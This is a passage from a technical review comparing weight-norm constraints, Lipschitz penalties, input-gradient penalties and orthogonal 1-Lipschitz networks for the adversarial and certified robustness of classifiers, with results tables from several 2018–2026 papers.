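Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps, and the spectral sphere optimiser reached it in 19% fewer. But the spectral sphere optimiser's steps are slower, so it would take about 3% longer than Muon to reach that loss. Xie and colleagues recommend MuonSphere when compute is a concern, and it gave nearly all of the spectral sphere optimiser's gain in accuracy.

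The baselines were not fully tuned. All the methods used AdamW's best learning rate, which was half the best rate for Muon and the spectral sphere optimiser, and both baselines used a fixed weight decay of 0.1. The advantage over Muon is therefore less certain than it would be if each optimiser had been tuned separately.

The spectral constraint had a clearer effect on stability. Some internal signals were about 100 times as large under AdamW as under Muon or the spectral sphere optimiser. In a 200-layer model, AdamW's loss often jumped, while the spectral sphere optimiser gave the lowest and steadiest loss.

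### Generalisation and robustness

These results cover training efficiency, stability, loss on held-out text and a few scores on language tests. Neither the papers that introduced Hyperball and the spectral sphere nor the three on copying Hyperball measure the generalisation gap or adversarial robustness in their main experiments. Xiao and colleagues list generalisation as an open question, and Liu and colleagues warn that models with the same loss curve may perform differently on other tasks.

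In pretraining, a language model usually sees each passage only once or a few times, so it has little opportunity to overfit, and its training loss is already close to its loss on new text. Fixed norms therefore probably lower the loss on held-out text by making the model learn faster, not by reducing the generalisation gap. This makes the results weak evidence about image classifiers that train on the same pictures hundreds of times.

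Hyperball also gives no useful limit on the network's sensitivity, because the gains can grow to make up for the fixed norm and RMSNorm can amplify small signals, as batch normalisation can. Fixing the spectral norm instead does not prevent this.

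## Penalties that target the network's sensitivity directly

Keeping weights small reduces a network's sensitivity to its input indirectly. A penalty can instead act on the sensitivity itself, or on a bound for it, and such penalties have done far better than weight decay. On ImageNet, one achieved over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, another achieved slightly higher certified accuracy than several constrained networks. However, the constraint did better in the closest comparison of a penalty and a constraint on the same bound, which used text classifiers.

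### Rescaling between layers

Take a ReLU network with one weight per layer, which computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. Doubling $w_1$ doubles the output of the ReLU, and halving $w_2$ cancels this. The function stays the same, but the sum of squared weights changes:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output for positive $x$ | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $(w_1w_2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $4x$ | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | $4x$ | 8 | 16 |
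| 8 | 0.5 | $4x$ | 64.25 | 16 |

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that this makes weight decay ineffective, because training can lower the penalty by moving scale between layers without simplifying the function. With $K$ layers, the lowest value that rescaling can reach is

$$K\Bigl(\prod_k \|W_k\|_F^2\Bigr)^{1/K},$$

when every layer has the same Frobenius norm. In a 16-layer network, doubling the norm of one layer raises this minimum by only 9%.

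Their own penalty does not change when scale moves between layers:

$$\lambda_e\prod_k \|W_k\|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda_c\sum_k \frac{\|W_k\|_1}{\|W_k\|_F} ,$$

where $\|W_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The first term also limits sensitivity, because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm. The second favours matrices with many zeros. A row (3, 4) gives 7/5 = 1.4, while (5, 0) gives 1. For deep convolutional networks, they lowered the exponent on the last layer, so the penalty is immune only to rescaling among the convolutional layers.

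They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for changes of up to 0.01 and 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | Method | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Weight decay | 90.72 | 27.67 | 13.13 |
| | Parseval, orthogonality only | 88.72 | 34.63 | 1.46 |
| | New penalty | 91.06 | 28.57 | 16.23 |
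| Wide residual | Weight decay | 92.22 | 21.25 | 2.03 |
| | Full Parseval | 91.33 | 27.90 | 1.01 |
| | New penalty | 92.45 | 16.71 | 3.03 |
| | New penalty with averaging | 89.06 | 30.87 | 12.40 |

Used alone, the new penalty improved most results by no more than a few points, and it did worse than weight decay on the wide residual network under the smaller attack. Adding the weighted averaging from Parseval networks made it do much better there but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points. Liu, Cui and Chan tested weight decay at only one strength, 0.0001, but set the two coefficients of their own penalty separately for each network. On MNIST, a fully connected network's accuracy rose from 96.98% to 97.66% without an attack and from 87.68% to 90.09% under PGD with changes of up to 0.03. Adversarial training gave a much larger gain than any of these, raising the accuracy of VGG16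 with weight decay from 27.67% to 65.11% under the smaller attack.

The flaw in weight decay is also less serious than it looks. Once training has balanced the layers, the weight-decay term depends only on the product of their norms and increases with it. Training with either weight decay or the first term of the new penalty then has the same stationary points, up to rescaling, if the coefficients are matched. The choice between them should matter mainly when the layers are still unbalanced or the coefficient is badly chosen.

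There is some evidence that researchers have often set weight decay too low for robustness. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) re-examined a linear classifier that separates handwritten threes from sevens. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported 99% error for it under a one-step attack of size 0.25. A strong penalty on the squared weights reduced this to 64%, and an equally strong penalty on their absolute values reduced it to 43%. Error on unaltered images rose from 1.6% to about 4%. The one-step attack is the strongest possible $\ell_\infty$ attack on a linear model, so no other $\ell_\infty$ attack of the same size could produce higher error.

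Some effects of rescaling remain even when the penalty is on the product of the norms. Suppose a layer feeds two hidden units with weights of 1 each, and the next layer adds their outputs, also with weights of 1. The product of the two Frobenius norms is 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 10.1. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that rescaling single units can make the product of the spectral norms arbitrarily large in any ReLU network. They also searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer MNIST network and lowered this product from 26.78 to 21.94 without changing any output.

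### Penalties on the input gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input depends only on the function that the network computes, so no rescaling of the weights can alter it. If this gradient is (3, −4), a change of 0.01 in each input can raise the loss by about 0.07, and a change of Euclidean length 0.01 can raise it by about 0.05. The penalised objective is

$$E(W)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\operatorname{mean}_x \|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_*^2 ,$$

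where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on one image. The norm is the sum of absolute values for defence against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the Euclidean length for $\ell_2$ attacks.

Since the penalty contains a gradient, training has to differentiate a gradient, which is slow in large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided this by measuring how much the loss rises over a short step $h$ in the gradient's direction $d$:

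$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2 \approx \frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h} .$$

An earlier paper, *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018), penalised the average gradient and the largest gradient in each batch. On CIFAR-10, a weak penalty on the average alone lowered test error from 4.07% to 3.58% and raised the median $\ell_2$ change needed to fool the network from 0.09 to 0.30. The strongest combination of the two penalties raised the median change to 0.52, but it also raised test error to 5.98%. It gave little protection against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8 levels out of 255, which fooled the network on 93.7% of images, compared with 54.2% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

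Finlay and colleagues also proved that networks trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant generalise, at a rate that does not depend on the number of layers. But if the data vary in $m$ dimensions, their bound shrinks roughly as the number of examples to the power $-1/(m+2)$. With $m=20$, halving the bound takes about four million times as many examples. The proof also assumes a penalty on the true Lipschitz constant, which the largest gradient in a batch may greatly underestimate.

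Finlay and Oberman tested their version more thoroughly. They ran four attacks on each of 1,000 images, including one that uses no gradients, and counted the smallest change that succeeded. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, under $\ell_\infty$ changes:

| Training | No attack | 2 levels | 8 levels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
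| Adversarial, up to 2 levels | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, up to 8 levels | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The penalty gave most of the robustness of adversarial training in less than half the time. Adversarial training with changes of up to 2 levels was still more accurate on all three measures. On ImageNet, the penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose label is among the network's five best guesses) from 9.8% to 47.2% under changes of 2 levels, but only to 4.1% under changes of 8.

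The strongest result for an input-gradient penalty comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which applied an unsquared gradient penalty to a vision transformer on ImageNet. The network was tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, using $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4 levels. Accuracy under attack was 51.58% with the penalty, 56.12% with adversarial training and zero with ordinary training. On unaltered images, the penalised network scored 77.78% and the adversarially trained one 77.20%, both well below the 84.19% of ordinary training. Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training.

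The activation function may explain why earlier attempts did worse. A ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1, so the input gradient changes abruptly and gradient descent may fail to reduce it. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty, accuracy under attack was 6.82% with ReLUs and 30.00% with GELUs, which are smooth. With adversarial training, the choice made little difference, and accuracy was 31.60% with ReLUs and 32.64% with GELUs. Results from ReLU networks can therefore make gradient penalties look much weaker than they are.

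### A tighter bound in the directions that matter

None of these gradient penalties comes with a useful certificate. In their $\ell_\infty$ tests, Finlay and Oberman could not certify any images using a bound based on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Their other bound relied on sampled estimates and failed on some images.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, built a penalty from the certificate itself. Let $z_i(x)$ be the score for class $i$, $y$ the correct class, and $L_{yi}$ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference $z_y-z_i$. No change smaller than

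$$R(x)=\min_{i\ne y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}{L_{yi}}$$

can alter a correct prediction. Their training objective adds a term that falls as a smooth version of $R(x)$ rises, for every image that the network classifies correctly.

Suppose the correct class leads one rival by 2 points and another by 3, and the sensitivity bounds on those score differences are 4 and 10. Dividing each lead by its bound gives 0.5 and 0.3. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.3, so the second rival limits it despite having the lower score. Training can raise the radius by widening that lead or by making that difference less sensitive, whereas a uniform limit on the layers cannot target one pair of classes.

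The method also needs a bound that is reasonably tight, or the penalty will suppress sensitivity that the network does not have. A ReLU can be split into a linear part and a remainder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$. For two layers $G\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, this gives

$$L\le \tfrac12\|GW\|+\tfrac12\|G\|\,\|W\| ,$$

which is never larger than the usual product $\|G\|\,\|W\|$. If $W$ multiplies two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and $G$ multiplies the results by 0.1 and 1, the product is 1 and the new bound is 0.55. The true constant is 0.1. Fazlyab and colleagues extend the idea to any number of layers. In their MNIST network, the usual bound of $\sqrt2$ times the product averaged 2,760 over pairs of classes. Bounding each difference directly reduced the average to 266, and splitting the ReLUs as well reduced it to 64.

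These are their results under $\ell_2$ changes, in per cent. GloRo, an earlier method, uses the product of the layer norms during training. The constrained networks limit every layer to a Lipschitz constant of one.

| Dataset and size of change | Method | No attack | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary training | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| | Radius penalty | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
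| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| | Best constrained network | 71.1 | – | 63.8 |
| | Radius penalty | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
| | Constrained network | 26.6 | – | 19.5 |
| | Radius penalty | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the penalty had about 36 more certified images out of 10,000 than the best constrained network, which was much larger. Fazlyab and colleagues took the competitors' figures from earlier papers, so the training set-ups differ. Their Tiny-ImageNet result is more than four points below GloRo's, although they describe it as on par with the best methods. The CIFAR-10 result still shows that a network can have a competitive certificate without any hard limit on its layers.

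### Sensitivity near the data and elsewhere

An input-gradient penalty acts only at the training images, which can be an advantage. Suppose a network with one input uses the sign of its output to separate a class at $x=0$ from a class at $x=1$. The function $\tanh(10(x-0.5))$ puts the boundary halfway between the two points, so neither changes class until it moves by 0.5. Its slope is 10 at the boundary but only 0.002 at the two data points. A gradient penalty therefore hardly affects this function, whereas a Lipschitz limit of 1 would rule it out. A certificate based on the function's Lipschitz constant would guarantee the class only for changes of up to 0.1.

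Because of the same freedom, a penalty on the gradient at the data can fail to detect a weakness. The function $\tanh(100(x-0.1))$ also classifies both points correctly, and its slope at each is below one millionth, but moving the first point by just over 0.1 changes its class.

Sampling around each training point partly closes this gap. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever its output changes by more than a chosen multiple of the noise. A second stage assigns each output to the class of the nearest learned example. On MNIST, the two stages together kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.20, while the versions without the Lipschitz penalty almost completely failed. Khan and colleagues call their network Lipschitz-constrained but acknowledge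 that its robustness is empirical, because sampling can miss violations of the limit.

Other penalties act on the derivatives inside the network. *DREG* (2026) argues that spectral normalisation constrains every layer equally, regardless of where the instability starts, whereas a penalty on each layer's derivatives concentrates on the layers where they are large. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that an ordinary input-gradient penalty can lower the average gradient but leave the 99th percentile nearly four times as high as it is under a layer-wise penalty. A low average is therefore weak evidence of robustness on the most vulnerable images.

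### Promising a bound before training

A fixed penalty coefficient does not determine in advance how sensitive the trained network will be. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) calls a hard Lipschitz constraint "more of academic interest" because in practice a penalty usually replaces it. Brau and colleagues describe uses where a penalty would not be enough. In one simulation of analogue audio circuits, a repeated calculation converges only if the network's outputs for any two inputs are closer together than the inputs themselves. Some methods for private training add noise in proportion to a bound on each example's gradient, and need that bound before they see any data.

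A preset bound on the network's sensitivity is less useful for classification, because rescaling the last layer can meet any bound without changing the certified radius. The radius depends on the ratio of margin to sensitivity, which a penalty can also improve.

Few recent studies compare hard constraints and penalties on equal terms. Kuang and colleagues used several methods to train networks under the same Lipschitz limits. Adjusting a multiplier on the product of the layer norms gave a lower loss at most of these limits than four designs with built-in or more elaborate bounds. But every method enforced a limit, so the experiment does not test an ordinary penalty. They also replaced the usual activation functions with sines and cosines.

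The closest test is *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), which certifies text classifiers against a given number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. Its Lipschitz bound is the product of one norm per layer, and the margin divided by this bound, rounded down, gives the number of edits that cannot change the label. With a bound of 1, a margin of 2.4 certifies two edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the constrained classifier reached 38.80% certified accuracy for one edit and 13.93% for two.

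Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty on the same bound instead of holding it at 1. The penalty could not easily match the constraint, which needed no tuning. This is direct evidence that a constraint can be the more convenient way to train for certificates, but weaker evidence that a penalty cannot produce equally good classifiers, because a finer search over penalty coefficients might have found them.

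## Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of one

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, so does the whole network, and certifying the robustness of each prediction takes almost no extra computation. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, has the best certified results among image classifiers of this kind. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy against small $\ell_2$ changes is 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier network. Most of the recent progress came from larger networks and generated training images. In the closest comparison of a hard constraint with a penalty, the constraint added only 0.2 percentage points. Adversarial training still protects better against actual attacks.

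### Layers that preserve length

A bound of one is of little use if the layers shrink the signal. If each of 20 layers shrank every difference by 10%, only 12% of the difference between two images would reach the output. The margins would shrink with it, but the bound would still be one. Designers of these networks therefore prefer layers that preserve length, which orthogonal weight matrices do exactly.

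The activation function must also preserve the length of the gradient. A ReLU passes no gradient back through negative values, so most of these networks use a sorting activation instead. GroupSort2, also called MaxMin, takes the values in pairs and puts the larger one first, so (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). This only reorders the values, so the length of the gradient doesn't change. Two inputs can still move closer together, since (1, 3) and (3, 1) give the same output.

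The absolute value also works as an activation, because it changes only signs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that it differs from sorting pairs of entries only by a rotation. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83). Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives (3, 1), which is the original pair sorted in descending order.

Residual blocks need a change as well. The weighted average from Parseval networks keeps their constant at or below one, but it loses length when the two parts disagree. In the extreme case, the equal average of $x$ and $-x$ is zero. An orthogonal step avoids this loss. For a vector $v$, the layer

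$$x \;\mapsto\; x-\frac{2}{\|v\|^2}\,v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v^\top x)$$

keeps $x$ unchanged on one side of a plane and reflects it through the plane on the other. It contains both a residual connection and an activation, and it preserves the length of every gradient. With a whole matrix in place of $v$, the layer still has a constant of at most one but may shorten some gradients.

### A certificate from one forward pass

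With a constant of one, the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, so a single forward pass gives both the prediction and its certificate. Most papers report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest radius allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, or of about 0.65 levels in every colour value.

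The main alternative for large images is randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and picks the most common label. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. It is also slower, which matters most when a network has to label every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certified such a network about 600 times faster than smoothing, taking under 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

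These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a certifier proved correct for exact arithmetic issued false certificates. An adversary who controls the weights can produce such certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To correct for this, Murray calculates a separate bound on the rounding error and allows for it in the certificate.

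### Ways to keep a matrix orthogonal

Most methods calculate an orthogonal matrix at every training step from an unconstrained matrix $V$, which the optimiser adjusts. In the table, $A$ stands for $V-V^\top$.

| Method | Orthogonal matrix | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | $\exp(A)$ | Several convolutions per layer, even after training |
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | A matrix inverse |
| LOT | $(VV^\top)^{-1/2}V$ | Many approximation steps and much memory |
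| BRO | $I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ | A single layer reaches only some orthogonal matrices |

The first formula works because the exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is a rotation. If $A$ has entries $0$, $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0$, then $\exp(A)$ turns vectors by 0.1 radians. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley formula cannot produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out a half-turn.

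*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the BRO layer to avoid the approximations in SOC and LOT. SOC cuts off an infinite series, which can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above one. LOT failed to produce an orthogonal layer from a standard random starting point, even with 64-bit numbers. BRO reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. For example, with $V=(1,1)^\top$ it maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length.

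Convolutions need more computation and memory. Cayley, LOT and BRO use a Fourier transform to turn a convolution into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and the calculation uses complex numbers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small pictures, LOT ran out of memory at two of the three network sizes that Lai and colleagues tried. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) collects efficient versions of several such layers.

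### How LipNeXt trains orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself and needs no formula in the forward pass. Its optimiser moves each matrix $X$ along the orthogonal manifold, the curved set of all orthogonal matrices:

1. It calculates the gradient and removes the part that points off the manifold.
2. A version of Adam turns the rest into a small antisymmetric update $\Delta$.
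3. It replaces $X$ with $X\exp(\Delta)$, a product of two orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself.

The exponential would normally make this slow. But large networks need learning rates of around 0.001, so $\Delta$ is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. If its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use

$$\exp(\Delta)\approx I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2 .$$

They add one or two more terms for larger updates and calculate the full exponential only when the norm exceeds 1. For a rotation of 0.1 radians in a plane, which takes one extra term, the approximation shortens vectors by about four parts in a million.

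Such errors accumulate, so the optimiser resets all the singular values to one after each pass through the data. Every few steps, it also undoes half of the recent change in the weights, which steadies training. Removing either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost one percentage point.

The method imposes a hard constraint in the usual sense, although Hu and colleagues call it "constraint-free" because the optimiser works directly on the manifold.

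### Shifts in place of convolutions

The optimiser handles square matrices, not convolution filters, so LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one position in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. One block computes

$$Z=\sigma\bigl(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\bigr),$$

where $M$ and $R$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, $S$ is the shift, and $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the learned numbers $p$ mark each position. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which also has a constant of one.

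Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, in which case it shifts the image and may reverse its sign. This is because the filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. For a filter $(a,b,c)$, a shift of two positions leaves only $ac$ in the dot product, so $a$ or $c$ must be zero. A shift of one position then rules out a second non-zero entry.

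This argument works only if the filter is much smaller than the image, a condition that the published theorem omits. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances. The omission does not affect LipNeXt, because its shifts preserve distances regardless of filter size.

Without any shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also did harm, giving 79.0%.

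### Certified accuracy in 2026

The main earlier competitors are BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, and LiResNet, which penalises its Lipschitz bound. AOL rescales its matrices so that their norms stay at or below one. These are accuracies in per cent, without generated training images:

| Dataset | Network | Weights (millions) | No change | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
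|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| | BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
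| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

AOL remains ahead at the largest radius on CIFAR-10, though it is much less accurate on unaltered images. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and add training images generated by a diffusion model. With these images, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. On the same two measures for CIFAR-100, it reached 63.6% and 55.2%, compared with 61.6% and 49.1% for the best earlier network.

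ImageNet had been the weak point of Lipschitz-based certification. Hu and colleagues trained separate versions of LipNeXt for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1:

| Network | Weights | Generated images | No change, 36/255 version | Certified at 36/255 | No change, radius 1 version | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
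| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The largest gain is eight points, at radius 1, but the earlier network had a fortieth as many weights. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt beats BRONet trained with generated images by half a point.

LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. With a billion weights, it took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million. Part of this speed comes from using 16-bit numbers, which sometimes caused overflow in LiResNet. Brau and colleagues warn that, at such low precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

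No later work in 2026 appears to have improved on these results. LipNeXt is the newest certified image classifier in the October tutorial by Brau and colleagues. A July paper on a much smaller network reports 63.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255, but its subject is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Why one is only a choice of scale

A Lipschitz constant of one does not in itself make a network robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions and is just as easy to fool.

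The limit also does not prevent a network from learning complicated boundaries between classes, because it restricts how steeply the scores change and not the shape of the boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

Fixing the constant still affects training, because the usual loss depends on the size of the scores. An unconstrained network can lower the loss on correctly classified images by scaling up all its scores, without moving any boundary. A fixed constant rules this out, so training has to lower the loss by moving the boundaries further from the images.

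How strongly it does so depends on the temperature, a number that rescales the scores inside the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by it, whereas most other authors divide. Call the multiplier $s$. With two classes, training gives an image with margin $m$ a relative weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{sm}} .$$

At $s=1$, a misclassified image with a margin of −0.2 has a weight of 0.55, and a correctly classified one with a margin of 0.2 has a weight of 0.45, so training puts almost as much emphasis on widening existing margins as on correcting mistakes. At $s=32$, the weights are 0.998 and 0.002, so training focuses on the mistakes. Raising the multiplier therefore favours accuracy over wide margins. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the same adjustment in a network that finds objects in images.

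The multiplier also controls the generalisation gap. When Béthune and colleagues trained on parts of CIFAR-10, a small multiplier gave similar accuracy on training and validation images, but that accuracy soon stopped improving as they added data. An unconstrained network had a large gap, and constrained networks approached its validation accuracy as the multiplier grew. As with the penalised linear classifiers on MNIST, a smaller gap did not mean better predictions.

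### Choosing the scale automatically

Multiplying the scores by $s$ during training is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of $s$. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to choose the constant automatically. They aim for a calibrated network, in which, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

After each pass through the data, LiST finds the temperature $T$ that would best calibrate the network on held-out images if it divided the scores. The Lipschitz limit then changes to

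$$L \leftarrow L/T .$$

If the limit is 40 and the network is overconfident, with $T=1.1$, the next limit is $40/1.1$, or about 36.4. On CIFAR-10 the limit settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 gave results within 3% of one another. If all 18 layers have the same norm, a limit of 34.7 allows each a norm of about 1.22.

Training with a limit of 32 produced a much more accurate network. Rescaling the scores of a finished 1-Lipschitz network could not have the same effect, because it does not change the network's decisions. It did improve calibration, which was best when the scores were multiplied by 1.85.

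The best limit fell from 34.7 with 50,000 training images to 5.2 with 1,000. This suggests that tighter limits suit smaller datasets, although Chiron and colleagues chose the limits for calibration and did not compare them with unconstrained training at each dataset size.

Subtracting an offset from the correct class's score during training favours robustness, because that class then has to win by a larger margin. Calibration selects one point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and changing the offset moves the network along it.

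### Comparison with unconstrained and adversarial training

Chiron and colleagues also trained unconstrained networks with a similar 18-layer design. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. The attack is AutoAttack with $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, while the certificates cover only changes of up to 0.14.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 0.28 | – |
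| Adversarial | 86.99 | 61.88 | – |
| Fixed limit, $L=1$ | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Fixed limit, $L=4$ | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Fixed limit, $L=32$ | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| Fixed limit, $L=128$ | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.93 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

Adversarial training gives clearly better empirical robustness than the constrained networks at the same norm and radius. Its accuracy under attack is almost nine points higher than that of the most robust constrained network, and its accuracy on unaltered images is ten points higher. At similar accuracy on unaltered images, its lead under attack is over 18 points. The constrained networks trained for about 2,200 passes through the data, against 200 for adversarial training. Unlike adversarial training, they provide a proof of robustness.

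With the standard loss, $L=4$ did better than a limit of one on all three measures. At $L=128$, almost no image had a certificate for changes of 0.14, yet about a third withstood attacks of 0.5. The certificate therefore greatly understated the network's robustness, which was far greater than the ordinary network's. The limit may not explain all of the difference between the two networks, because the constrained networks also had different activations and no ordinary batch normalisation.

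How much ordinary accuracy these networks lose depends on the dataset. The largest LipNeXt for CIFAR-10 reached 92.7%, close to the ordinary network's 92.95%, but it was much larger and its training data included generated images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 57.0% is far below the 84.19% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained from an ordinarily trained vision transformer.

### Where the certified gains came from

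Lai and colleagues compared a penalty with hard constraints in the LiResNet design, changing only the main convolutional layers. All the networks used the same loss and generated images. The penalised version estimates each layer's norm and includes the resulting Lipschitz bound in the loss.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, no change | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, no change | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 |
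|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 86.7 | 78.1 | 61.1 | 48.9 |
| BRO | 87.2 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| SOC | 86.6 | 78.2 | 60.9 | 48.9 |
| Cayley | 86.7 | 77.7 | 61.1 | 48.7 |
| LOT | 85.7 | 76.4 | 59.4 | 47.6 |

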